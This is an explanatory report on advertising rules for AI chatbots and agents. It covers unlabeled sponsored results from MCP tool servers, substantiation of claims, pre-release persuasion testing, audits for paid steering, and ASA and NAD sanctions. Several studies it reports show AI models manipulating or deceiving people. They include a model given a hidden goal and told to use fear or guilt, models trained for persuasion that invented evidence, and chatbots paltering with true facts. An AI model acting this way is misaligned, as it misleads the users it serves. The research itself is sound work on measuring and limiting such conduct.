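AI agents use outside software for tasks such as shopping or booking. Many do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that lets an AI model call tools on other companies' servers. Suppose a user asks an agent to find headphones. The agent calls a shopping tool, and the tool's server returns a list with a paid product at the top marked "[Sponsored]". The model then writes a recommendation based on the list. If it includes the paid product but leaves out the marker, the user sees an unlabeled ad, even though the server disclosed the sponsorship.

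American and EU rules both assume that a person sees the ad and its label together. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to show users that an item is an ad, whose ad it is and why they are seeing it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data, these disclosures are only text that the model may repeat, rewrite or drop.

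Such ads are still rare. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). They then sent harmless test queries to the servers' tools and received ads from 226. The true number is probably higher, because they could not examine servers that require a login.

The 226 servers returned 6,499 ads. Pouryousef and colleagues checked each for five kinds of information drawn from the American and EU rules:

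| Information given with the ad | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit "Sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |

None of this information accompanied 42.2% of the ads. The destination was hidden in 64.9% of the links, usually behind a redirect, so an agent would have to open the link to learn where it led. The servers often tailored their ads to the query, even when only the user's purpose changed and not the topic, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same.

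Most of the ads that the researchers could trace came from the servers' own operators, mainly as affiliate links. They identified 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents and chat apps, but only ten servers mentioned one in their descriptions. This is closer to influencer marketing than to ChatGPT, because a disclosure rule would have to reach every operator. The researchers could not identify who had placed 41.7% of the ads they tried to trace, so networks may place more of the ads than these figures suggest.

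### How agents respond to a label

People often overlook sponsorship labels or give them little weight, but AI agents seem to respond to them. In tests of AI shopping agents, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag, which a shopping site gives to products it recommends, made them much more likely to. The product's position on the page also had a large effect that varied by model.

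An agent that discounts paid placements might protect users better than they would protect themselves. But the discount also gives sellers and tool operators a reason to omit the label, as influencers do when they fear losing followers. An operator who labels an affiliate link may lose the sale to one who doesn't. The effect of the "Overall Pick" badge also gives sites a reason to favour a product by awarding it the badge instead of selling it a labelled position.

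How much an agent penalises sponsored items may depend on whom it works for. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma in which the penalty weakened when the agent's instructions said it served a booking platform rather than the traveller. A shopper who uses a retailer's own assistant may therefore get less protection than one who sends a personal agent to the same shop.

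It is unclear whether Anthropic's no-ads commitment covers sponsored results from third-party tools. The company wants Claude to buy and book things for people, provided that the user, not an advertiser, starts the interaction. But a user might connect Claude to a shopping tool that returns sponsored products without labeling them. Anthropic would not have sold an ad, and the user would have chosen the tool, yet Claude's recommendation could reflect a payment that neither Anthropic nor the user knew about.

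### A label attached to each item

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard annotation to each ad in a tool's results. It would mark the item as sponsored and give the advertiser, the reason the ad was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's app, such as a chat program, would read these fields directly and display them beside the item, so the label would no longer depend on the model repeating it.

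Some evidence suggests that the format would help. Ads that already used separate data fields included three of the five kinds of information on average, compared with 1.17 for ads with only a marker in the text. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted, because a dedicated field automatically labels the ad and separates it from the other results. Operators who add such fields may also be more willing to disclose.

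The annotation would still rely on honest operators, because one who now hides an affiliate link could leave the fields empty. Apps and tool directories could catch some of these omissions by comparing the declarations with the links, since many affiliate links contain a recognisable code. Existing ad blockers would be little help, as the most widely used list of advertising addresses matched only 4.5% of the ads. The makers of popular apps have more leverage, because they could refuse to connect to tools that repeatedly failed to declare their ads.

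The user may want to know whether the agent would have chosen different headphones if the maker had not paid the shopping tool. Even a complete annotation, which could disclose the payment, would not show this.

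## Proof of claims and checks before publication

A label can show who paid for a message, but not whether the message is true. Advertising rules deal with truth mainly through substantiation, which requires advertisers to have evidence for their objective claims. A regulator can therefore act against an unsupported claim without proving it false.

### How much evidence is enough

In a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision, the FTC set out the American rule that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for the factual claims in its advertising. If a company says its shampoo halves hair loss, customers assume it has good grounds for saying so, and they would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the company had none. A company without a reasonable basis has therefore misled customers about its evidence, even if the shampoo turns out to work.

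An ad that mentions its evidence sets its own standard. "Clinically proven" requires clinical proof, and the FTC expects a company that advertises "two out of three doctors recommend" to have a reliable survey showing exactly that. If the ad mentions no evidence, the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
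- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The standard of proof therefore rises with the stakes. A false claim that a pill prevents strokes could kill someone, so the company needs strong evidence even if trials are expensive. Requiring a trial before a company could call its soap lemon-scented would only deprive buyers of useful information. In the 1984 decision, which concerned the pain-relief cream Aspercreme, the FTC required two well-controlled clinical trials.

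Advertisers also need evidence for what an ad reasonably implies. Evidence obtained after the ad runs doesn't undo the violation, but the FTC may consider it when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, or how broad an order should be.

The main exception is puffery, exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. A café can call its coffee the best in the world without proof, but needs a survey to say that seven in ten people prefer it. The British code has a similar exception. Context can turn puffery into a factual claim, as a US appeals court found in 2000 when Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court considered the slogan harmless by itself, but misleading beside ads that compared the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the slogan affected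 what people bought.

### Claims about AI products

The NAD applies the same rule to companies that advertise AI. In 2025 it closed four such cases from its own monitoring, according to BBB National Programs. In one, an advertiser claimed that its AI tool made people more productive, but the supporting study showed only that users felt more productive. People can feel more productive without working faster, so the NAD recommended changing the claim.

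The advertising lawyer Gonzalo Mon describes several other cases in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*. Samsung advertised a refrigerator that "automatically recognizes" its contents so that owners "always know" what is inside. It recognised 37 foods, and only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. A baby monitor's maker promised that an AI feature would help ensure a child's safety, but based this claim on small tests with no documented method.

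Apple advertised in September 2024 that its Apple Intelligence features were "available now", although several were not. A note at the bottom of the page said that some would arrive in later updates, but the National Advertising Division did not accept fine print that contradicted the headline. In May 2026, the plaintiffs in a class action over the same issue asked a court to approve a $250 million settlement.

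In 2025, the NAD accepted every challenged claim in only six of the 92 cases that ended with the NAD accepting claims, the advertiser changing or dropping them, or both. This suggests that many companies carefully examine their evidence only after publishing a claim, when someone asks for proof. Challengers presumably target weak claims, so these figures don't show that most ads lack evidence.

### Checking ads before they run

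Clearcast, a company owned by Britain's main commercial broadcasters, checks nearly all television ads there before they air. The broadcasters are answerable to Ofcom for the ads they show. An agency normally sends Clearcast a script and evidence for its claims. Staff compare the script with the broadcast code, ask for better evidence or different wording, and later check the finished film. They can also restrict when the ad runs, for example by keeping it away from children's programmes. Clearcast's approval doesn't bind the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which has sometimes banned ads that Clearcast had approved.

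France has a similar system for television, run by the advertising industry's standards body, the ARPP. An agency can ask for advice on a script before filming, but the finished ad needs a favourable opinion from the ARPP before it can air. In both countries, advertisers have a strong reason to cooperate because broadcasters won't show an ad without clearance, and changing a script is much cheaper than reshooting a commercial.

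Advertisers in other British media can choose whether to ask for a check. ASA and CAP report that CAP's Copy Advice team answered 4,343 individual queries in 2025, and that their monitoring software scanned nearly 60 million online ads that year. Such advice helps companies that want to comply but does nothing about those that don't ask.

### Why nobody can clear a chatbot's answers

Pre-clearance depends on having a finished text that many people will see. A chatbot writes a new text for each user, so a clearance body could not keep up. Suppose it could check 100,000 scripts a year, which is probably more than Clearcast or the ARPP handles. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. If each of them received only one answer a week, ChatGPT would send 100 million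 answers a day, and checking one day's answers would take a thousand years. The actual number of answers is certainly higher, since many conversations contain several.

Some material can still be checked in advance. If an advertiser supplies the text of an ad that a chatbot inserts into an answer, a standards body can review it like any other ad. A shampoo company could also give its own sales chatbot a list of claims that it has evidence for, and tell it to make no others. But if the chatbot turns "may reduce hair loss" into "stops hair loss", it has made a new claim that nobody has checked. The company would have to test how often this happens.

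### Testing the model before release

Testing a model before release is the nearest equivalent to clearing a script, though it measures how the model tends to behave and doesn't approve any particular answer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities they test for, but they have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the four risks it tracked. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, so a model's persuasiveness was no longer one of the measured capabilities that could hold up a release. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

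Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, leading to harm on a severe scale. Advertising codes apply at a far lower level, where a standards body can act over one misleading shampoo ad. A chatbot could mislead large numbers of shampoo buyers without coming near DeepMind's threshold.

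*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two health supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as moving them towards a riskier fund, and was told not to deceive them. For the rest, the model was also told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by giving up part of their bonus to support a cause.

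The model generally changed more minds than the cards did on policy and investments, but its advantage was less consistent on health. In the policy conversations, it used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. The extra manipulation did not make it significantly more persuasive in those conversations. Counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

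Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. A single approval of a model may therefore not be enough, because a good result with British voters may not hold for Indian investors. Clearcast has an easier job because everyone sees the same film it approved.

### When persuasion costs accuracy

A pre-release test should probably measure accuracy and persuasion together, because improving one can damage the other. The best evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared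 them with people who had no such conversation.

Conversation worked better than a written message. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word text, and between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later. The researchers then varied four things that might make a model more persuasive:

- **Size:** A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect.
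- **Further training:** Two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size, which differed in the training OpenAI gave them afterwards, were 3.5 points apart.
- **Personal information:** Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point on average.
- **Instructions:** Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values did less well.

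The successful methods all produced more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions.

The researchers then used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims. It rated 81% of them accurate, but the share fell when the models became more persuasive. With the instruction to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of the newer GPT-4o's claims was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. Other changes had smaller or different effects:

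| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on persuasive past conversations (open models) | No significant change | +4.9 points |
| Telling a model to make facts up | No significant change | −2.5 points |

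The last row matters most for regulation. Telling a model to invent false claims did not make it more persuasive, as it should have if false claims were what persuaded people. The instruction changed accuracy only slightly, though, so this was not a very powerful test. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

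The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate. The participants were paid, and few people may otherwise choose to spend nine minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot.

More recent evidence suggests that a better model can avoid much of the trade-off. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) gave the same fact-heavy instructions to GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. It made nearly three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier experiments, and the same checking method rated 95.7% of them accurate. The model still moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. This effect isn't directly comparable with those in the earlier experiments, because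 they picked 60 issues on which people had already proved persuadable. But the result shows that a chatbot can be both accurate and very persuasive.

A company could still lose that accuracy by training a model for persuasion alone. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to play prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six, although nobody had told the models to lie.

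Penalising dishonest and coercive tactics during training cut the models' use of them by more than half, but also made the models somewhat less persuasive. The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion. Models trained to recognise invented evidence learned to do so almost perfectly, but they still used dishonest tactics about as often as before.

The juror was another AI model, and Wei and colleagues found that its belief tended to change more when there was fabrication. This differs from Hackenburg and colleagues' result with people, and human jurors might be harder to fool. The experiment is still a warning for any company that trains a sales chatbot on completed purchases, because the training would reward a sale won with an invented fact as much as one won honestly.

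### What a truthfulness rule would catch

A rule requiring chatbots to make only accurate claims would do some good, because people can't be relied on to notice the errors themselves. Jones and colleagues asked participants questions about science, logic and probability and let them discuss some of their answers with an AI assistant. When nobody told participants the correct answers afterwards, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

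*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule. The researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points. The model's ability to argue people out of a theory hardly changed, so the rule weakened misleading arguments much more than accurate ones.

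The effect fell partly because the model abandoned its task in some conversations, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect, even though only about 6% of its checkable claims were clearly false in this version of the experiment.

Costello and colleagues call misleading people with true statements "paltering". A chatbot can mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s, leave out the evidence about the present case, and let the user draw the conclusion. Software that checks one sentence at a time would miss this because each sentence is true.

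Advertisers need evidence for what an ad implies as well as what it states, so advertising law is better prepared than fact-checking to deal with true facts used misleadingly. If a chatbot used true facts to suggest that aircraft were spraying the public with chemicals, that standard would require evidence of the spraying. It is harder to establish what a private chat implied, because only one person saw it, whereas the FTC can survey consumers about an ad that thousands of them have seen.

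Even this standard would not cover most political persuasion. "Britain should build more prisons" is an opinion, so nobody can substantiate it, and a chatbot could support it with ten accurate facts while leaving out ten equally accurate ones against it. Advertising rules also allow a lot of one-sidedness. A car ad doesn't have to mention that a rival's model is cheaper to insure, and buyers make allowances because they know the manufacturer is trying to sell them a car.

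Chatbot users may not know that they need to make the same allowance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told some participants only that they were talking to an AI. This made no real difference, and opinion still moved by 13.1 points. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. In that group, the effect fell by roughly half, to 6.3 points, although the chatbot was the same and its claims were about as accurate.

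This is a much larger reduction than the "Sponsored" label and warning produced in the book-shopping experiment, perhaps because the disclosure was so specific. But participants saw the disclosure only once, and might pay less attention if they saw it often. It also works only if the operator discloses the real instructions, which users cannot check.

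## Finding breaches: complaints, competitors and monitoring

Standards bodies learn of possible breaches from public complaints, from companies reporting their competitors' ads, and from searches by their own staff. The ASA once relied mainly on the public and now puts more effort into searching, while the NAD gets most of its cases from competitors.

### Complaints from the public

In 2025 the ASA resolved just over 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads, and the vast majority came from the public. According to the ASA's breakdown of the year's cases, staff closed 22,220 without an investigation, investigated 2,794 informally and investigated 383 formally. The average cost in 2024 was about £75 for a case that needed no further investigation and £869 for one investigated formally, according to the ASA's *Performance against our 2024 objectives*.

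Complaints from the public also lead to many of the ASA's published rulings. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found that consumers made 65% of the complaints behind rulings published between mid-May and mid-August 2025, up from 44% in the previous quarter, when the ASA itself accounted for another 22%.

Complaints let a regulator monitor a whole country's advertising cheaply, because the audience does the work. People may also object to something that no regulator had thought to look for. But the method works best when many people see the same ad. In 2025, reported television ads drew about four complaints each, and reported online ads barely more than one. Part of the gap comes from commercials that offended many viewers. But broadcast ads also drew more complaints when the objection was that an ad misled people, at 1.4 each compared with 1.1 for other ads. If most reported online ads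 have a single complainant, many others probably have none.

People can report only the breaches they notice. Viewers can tell when a commercial is offensive, but buyers can't tell by looking at an air purifier whether its filter works as well as the box claims.

### Complaints from competitors

A rival manufacturer can have the purifier tested in a laboratory. In 2025 the NAD closed 143 cases. Competitors brought 106 of them, the NAD opened 34 through its own monitoring, public-interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none.

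Competitors have a strong motive to complain, because a false claim can take sales from them. A company that loses a tenth of its market has far more reason to pay for tests and lawyers than a customer who wastes $8 on toothpaste. Competitors also know how the product works and which tests would expose a weak claim. The BBB National Programs case list includes a complaint by Dyson against Vesync over air purifiers, and one by Vesync against another air purifier maker.

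Competitors also monitor whether advertisers comply with decisions. Of the 143 cases, 24 were about compliance with an earlier decision, and competitors brought 23 of those. AT&T's challenge to one set of T-Mobile's claims led to two such cases in the same year.

The weakness of relying on competitors is that they choose targets that suit them. The oral care company GuruNanda challenged Procter & Gamble four times over Crest products, and the NAD found the claims fully supported in three cases. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk brought nine cases against clinics, pharmacies and other sellers of compounded (pharmacy-mixed) versions of their weight-loss drugs. Those cases protected the two companies' sales, though they may well have protected patients too.

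The NAD still decides each case on the evidence, so a complainant's self-interest affects which ads the NAD examines more than what it concludes about them. The larger problem is the cases that no competitor brings, since a company is unlikely to challenge a claim its whole industry makes or a practice it uses itself. The NAD can bring some of these cases through its own monitoring, as it did with 12 influencer cases in 2025. When it chooses what to monitor, it considers whether the ads target vulnerable people, whether government regulators have left a gap, and whether consumers can evaluate the claims themselves.

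### How the ASA searches for problem ads

In 2012 the ASA spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025 the shares were 45% and 38%, according to the ASA. Much of the proactive work now relies on its Active Ad Monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through online ads. Cryptocurrency ads, which must carry a risk warning and must not encourage people to invest with borrowed money, show how it works:

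1. The system collects ads from social media, search engines and websites, using public sources, the ASA's own tools and proprietary datasets.
2. AI models pick out the ads relevant to a topic, in this case cryptocurrency.
3. The models flag ads that probably break a rule, for example because the risk warning is missing.
4. ASA experts review a weekly list of flagged ads, with an explanation of each possible problem.
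5. Staff contact the advertisers responsible for real breaches and, where necessary, ask the platform to take the ads down.
6. The ASA feeds what it has learned back into the system.

The system scanned about 3 million ads in 2023, 28 million in 2024 and nearly 60 million in 2025. Scanning produces far more leads than formal cases. According to the ASA, the system led to 41 published rulings in 2024, nearly 15% of the total.

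### The alcohol trial

In most projects the system looks for a particular problem that staff have described in advance. The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes a broader trial that year, which used a large language model to check ads against every British rule on alcohol advertising. The system collected nearly 6,000 paid online ads from one month. The model was given the rules, examples from earlier rulings and the principles that ASA experts apply, and it flagged suspect ads with reasons. For example, it flagged the phrase "Gentle on the Waistline" because alcohol ads may not make claims about weight control.

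Experts then reviewed every flagged ad and found that about 40% were possible breaches. They also checked a sample of the ads the model had passed, and estimated that it had caught about 65% of all problem ads. The 65% figure is probably less certain, because a sample of passed ads would contain few breaches to count.

The ASA judged 96% of ads for alcoholic drinks very likely compliant, 2% very likely non-compliant and 2% borderline. But about 48% of ads for alcohol-free drinks had a possible problem, nearly always a missing or unclear statement of alcoholic strength. The statement matters to people who need to avoid even 0.5% alcohol, but few drinkers would notice if it were missing, let alone complain. The trial also found other suspect ads that had drawn no complaints.

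The model did best on definite rules and poorly on rules that need context, such as the rule against implying that drinking brings social success. Most questions about whether a chatbot has manipulated someone also tend to depend on context.

### Why ads removed do not measure compliance

The ASA reports that its work led advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 ads in 2025. The total is a fair measure of activity, but not of how well advertisers obey the rules. The figures for three years show why:

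| Year | Ads scanned | Ads amended or removed | Of these, not for prescription-only medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 27,378 | about 1,500 |
| 2024 | 28 million | 33,903 | 2,475 |
| 2025 | 59.6 million | 22,383 | 399 |

Scanning increased twentyfold, yet removals fell. Nearly all the removals concerned prescription-only medicines, which companies may not advertise to the public, so the total depends heavily on how much effort the ASA puts into that subject. The figure in the last column fell by 84% in 2025, according to the ASA. Advertisers of other products might have become more careful, or the ASA might have spent less time on those products, but we can't tell which from the count.

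Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many ads were checked. The ASA says that after it ruled against several airlines for calling their flights "sustainable" or "eco-friendly" without enough evidence, it checked about 140,000 airline ads and found five clear breaches. Even if the software missed a third of the breaches, as in the alcohol trial, the rate would be tiny. If 20,000 ads had been removed out of the same number checked, that would indicate much lower compliance.

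### What AI conversations do not supply

To complain, a member of the public has to notice a problem and be able to show it to someone else. Users can take a screenshot of an ad below a chatbot's answer, but paid steering within the answer is much harder to notice. In the book-shopping experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people whom the undisclosed chatbot tried to persuade noticed any steering. Someone who suspects it has only one answer to show, and the same question might produce a different answer for the next person. In 2025 the ASA received three complaints about ads on voice assistants, although that may partly be because voice assistants carry few ads.

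A competitor also needs to see the message, but it can look for it without waiting for a customer to complain. A shoe company that suspects a rival of paying for a chatbot's recommendations can ask the chatbot thousands of questions and count how often each brand appears. Firms that sell generative engine optimisation already do this for their clients. AI companies could test each other the same way, and Anthropic, which sells an ad-free chatbot, would benefit from catching a competitor steering users. Competitors are therefore likely to be a better source of cases about paid steering than the public. But their tests would show only how often a brand appeared, not whether anyone had paid for it.

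Unpaid persuasion may leave no competitor with lost sales to complain about. A political party would object if a chatbot turned voters against it, but no rival seller would complain on behalf of a student who left university after an hour's conversation with a chatbot.

Monitoring requires access to the messages. The ASA can scan 60 million ads because they are public. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT conversations stay private, and a regulator that read them all would endanger users more than most misleading ads do. The ads shown beside the conversations also vary from person to person, because they depend partly on each user's chats.

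### Simulated users

Auditors can avoid the privacy problem by creating accounts for fictional people. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa did this in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they set up 91 accounts representing users from different income and racial groups, and used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

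Accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds of receiving an ad were about 2% lower for every extra $1,000 in median household income, and about 18% lower for an extra $10,000. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers might have targeted poorer users, or the simulated accounts might have had different kinds of conversations.

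No individual user could have discovered this pattern, because it appears only when someone compares many accounts. Lurie and colleagues studied which ads people received, but did not test whether payment changed ChatGPT's answers. That would have required knowing what ChatGPT would have said without the advertiser's money.

Commercial firms also sample ChatGPT's ads. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the search marketing company SE Ranking used 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25.94% of commercial prompts. Lurie and colleagues collected fewer than three ads for every 100 conversations. Both results can be right, because an audit's result can depend heavily on the prompts used, and someone shopping for a laptop is a more obvious target for ads than someone asking about history.

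OpenAI says it does not show ads near topics such as health, but SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts. This may not be a breach, since a commercial healthcare prompt could be about electric toothbrushes. But the result deserves a regulator's attention, and outsiders can produce leads like this without reading anyone's conversations.

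SE Ranking also found that the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source in 96.37% of cases. This is consistent with OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers, but it is weak evidence, because an answer can favour a brand without citing the brand's website.

The ASA has used simulated users itself. Over three months, it monitored the ads shown to five profiles (two children, two adults and one neutral) on 55 websites and 20 YouTube channels that were disproportionately popular with under-18s. Of the 82,657 ads served, 50 were age-restricted ads that were shown to a child's profile.

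The method has limits that more accounts will not remove. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists poor visibility, the difficulty of building a representative sample and the risk of biased conclusions. A new account lacks the years of conversations a real user may have had. Researchers often hide that their accounts are fake so that the platform treats them normally, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the legal obstacles to such work. Volunteers' own conversations would be more realistic data, but people willing to share them may not be typical users.

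### How many answers an auditor would need

Suppose a provider steers a fraction *p* of its answers, and an auditor checks *n* answers chosen at random. The chance that none of them is steered is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one steered answer, the auditor has to bring that figure down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

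The auditor needs a sample of 299 answers if the provider steers 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it steers 0.1%. A small research team could easily collect either sample.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every steered answer. If the auditor caught only 65% of them, as the ASA's model did with alcohol ads, the first figure would rise from 299 to 460, which is still manageable. The calculation also assumes a random sample, which is harder to get. A provider might steer only conversations about mortgages, or only those with users whose history suggests they are about to buy a house. An auditor who asked about running shoes from a new account would then find no steering, however many answers they checked.

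If an auditor finds no steering in 3,000 random answers, the rate is probably below 0.1% but may not be zero. ChatGPT gives at least 100 million answers a day, so a rate of 0.1% would mean at least 100,000 steered answers a day.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Finding a steered answer is only useful if the auditor can tell it from an honest one. Suppose an auditor has a detector with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of steered answers, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of honest ones. If 1% of answers are steered, a sample of 10,000 would produce these results:

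| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are right. The detector is good, but honest answers are so much more common than steered ones that even a low error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. If only 0.1% of answers were steered, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

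The ASA's alcohol model did better, with 40% of its flags correct, largely because possible breaches were more common. They made up about 4% of the ads for alcoholic drinks, counting borderline cases. The ASA could also tolerate the false alarms, because an expert can tell from an ad whether it implies that beer helps people stay slim. But an expert usually can't tell from a single recommendation for a running shoe whether someone paid for it.

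A second, independent test with the same accuracy would help. If the auditor ran it on the 590 flagged answers, about 78% of those flagged twice would be steered. But two detectors are unlikely to be independent, since both may wrongly flag an enthusiastic but honest recommendation.

But an auditor may not need to identify individual steered answers. With no steering, the detector would flag about 500 of the 10,000 answers, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 45. A count of 590 would therefore be good evidence that the provider was steering some of its users. That would justify asking the provider for its records, but not finding it in breach. The argument also depends on knowing the detector's error rate precisely. If the detector flagged 6% of unsteered answers instead of 5%, a provider that steered no one would produce about 600 flags.

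### Public archives of ads

Regulators can avoid some of this searching by requiring companies to publish the ads they carry. The EU's Digital Services Act requires TikTok to maintain a public library of commercial content, according to Apify, a company that sells web-scraping tools. Google has a similar archive and lets outside software search its data on ads shown in Europe. For ads shown elsewhere, it gives this access only to approved regulators and self-regulatory bodies.

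An ad archive lets people find ads that were never aimed at them. The Global Investigative Journalism Network advises reporters to search for keywords and names, save the relevant ads, and then follow shared text, accounts or destination websites to find other advertisers in the same network. Competitors and standards bodies can do the same. Where no law requires access, they depend on the platforms' cooperation. In 2024 the ASA got two major platforms to promise better access to ad libraries, and one had provided it by the end of the year.

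Ads beside a chatbot's answer would be easy to archive, because each is a separate item with a named advertiser. Paid steering would need a different kind of record, since the advertiser may not have supplied any text. The provider could publish who paid, which products the payment covered and what instructions it gave the model. Publishing this would help auditors choose which questions to ask without exposing any user's conversation. If the archive showed that a bank had paid for mortgage recommendations, an auditor would know to test questions about mortgages rather than use 3,000 samples on running shoes.

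A provider that secretly steered its users would leave the payment out of the archive, so outsiders would still have to sample answers. The archive would also miss unpaid persuasion. If a model learned in training to flatter users or favour one side of a political argument, there might be no payment or written instruction to publish. The best evidence would be in the conversations, which only the provider can examine on a large scale unless it lets outside evaluators work inside the company.

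## Sanctions and the law behind them

Finding a misleading ad achieves little unless the advertiser has a reason to stop. The ASA and the NAD cannot fine anyone, so they rely on publicity, on other companies refusing the advertiser's business, and, as a last resort, on a public authority.

### The ASA's sanctions, from mild to severe

Most advertisers change or withdraw an ad when the ASA tells them to. For the rest, CAP's *How the system works* describes a series of sanctions, which run roughly in this order of severity:

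1. The ASA publishes a ruling that names the advertiser. It does this every week, and the press often reports the rulings.
2. CAP sends media owners an "Ad Alert" about the advertiser. The alert may advise them to consult CAP before accepting its ads, or to refuse it space.
3. CAP asks search engines to remove the advertiser's paid ads if they link to a page that breaks the code.
4. The ASA lists the advertiser on its website as non-compliant, and may place its own ad in search results to warn people. It keeps a separate list of influencers.
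5. The ASA refers the advertiser to Trading Standards, which can demand a formal promise to stop and, failing that, ask a court for an injunction. An advertiser who ignores the injunction is in contempt of court.

CAP also has more specialised sanctions. If a company seems to have put up an offensive poster to get attention, the poster industry can make it submit its posters for checking, usually for two years. Royal Mail can withdraw its discounts on bulk mail.

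Refusing advertising space is probably the strongest sanction the industry controls, because it works even on an advertiser who doesn't care about bad publicity. Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo have volunteered to remove ads quickly when CAP notifies them of a breach. According to CAP, an advertiser who has already lost a formal case normally gets 24 hours to comply before CAP can send that notice, and other advertisers usually get two to five working days. CAP uses the procedure only for "clear-cut" breaches, which leave no reasonable room for another interpretation, and it must help get the ad reinstated if it makes a mistake.

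No media owner can refuse a company space on its own website, so the ASA depends more on publicity and the law there. Legal action is also uncertain. The ASA decides whether to refer an advertiser, but according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*, Trading Standards then decides independently whether to investigate or act.

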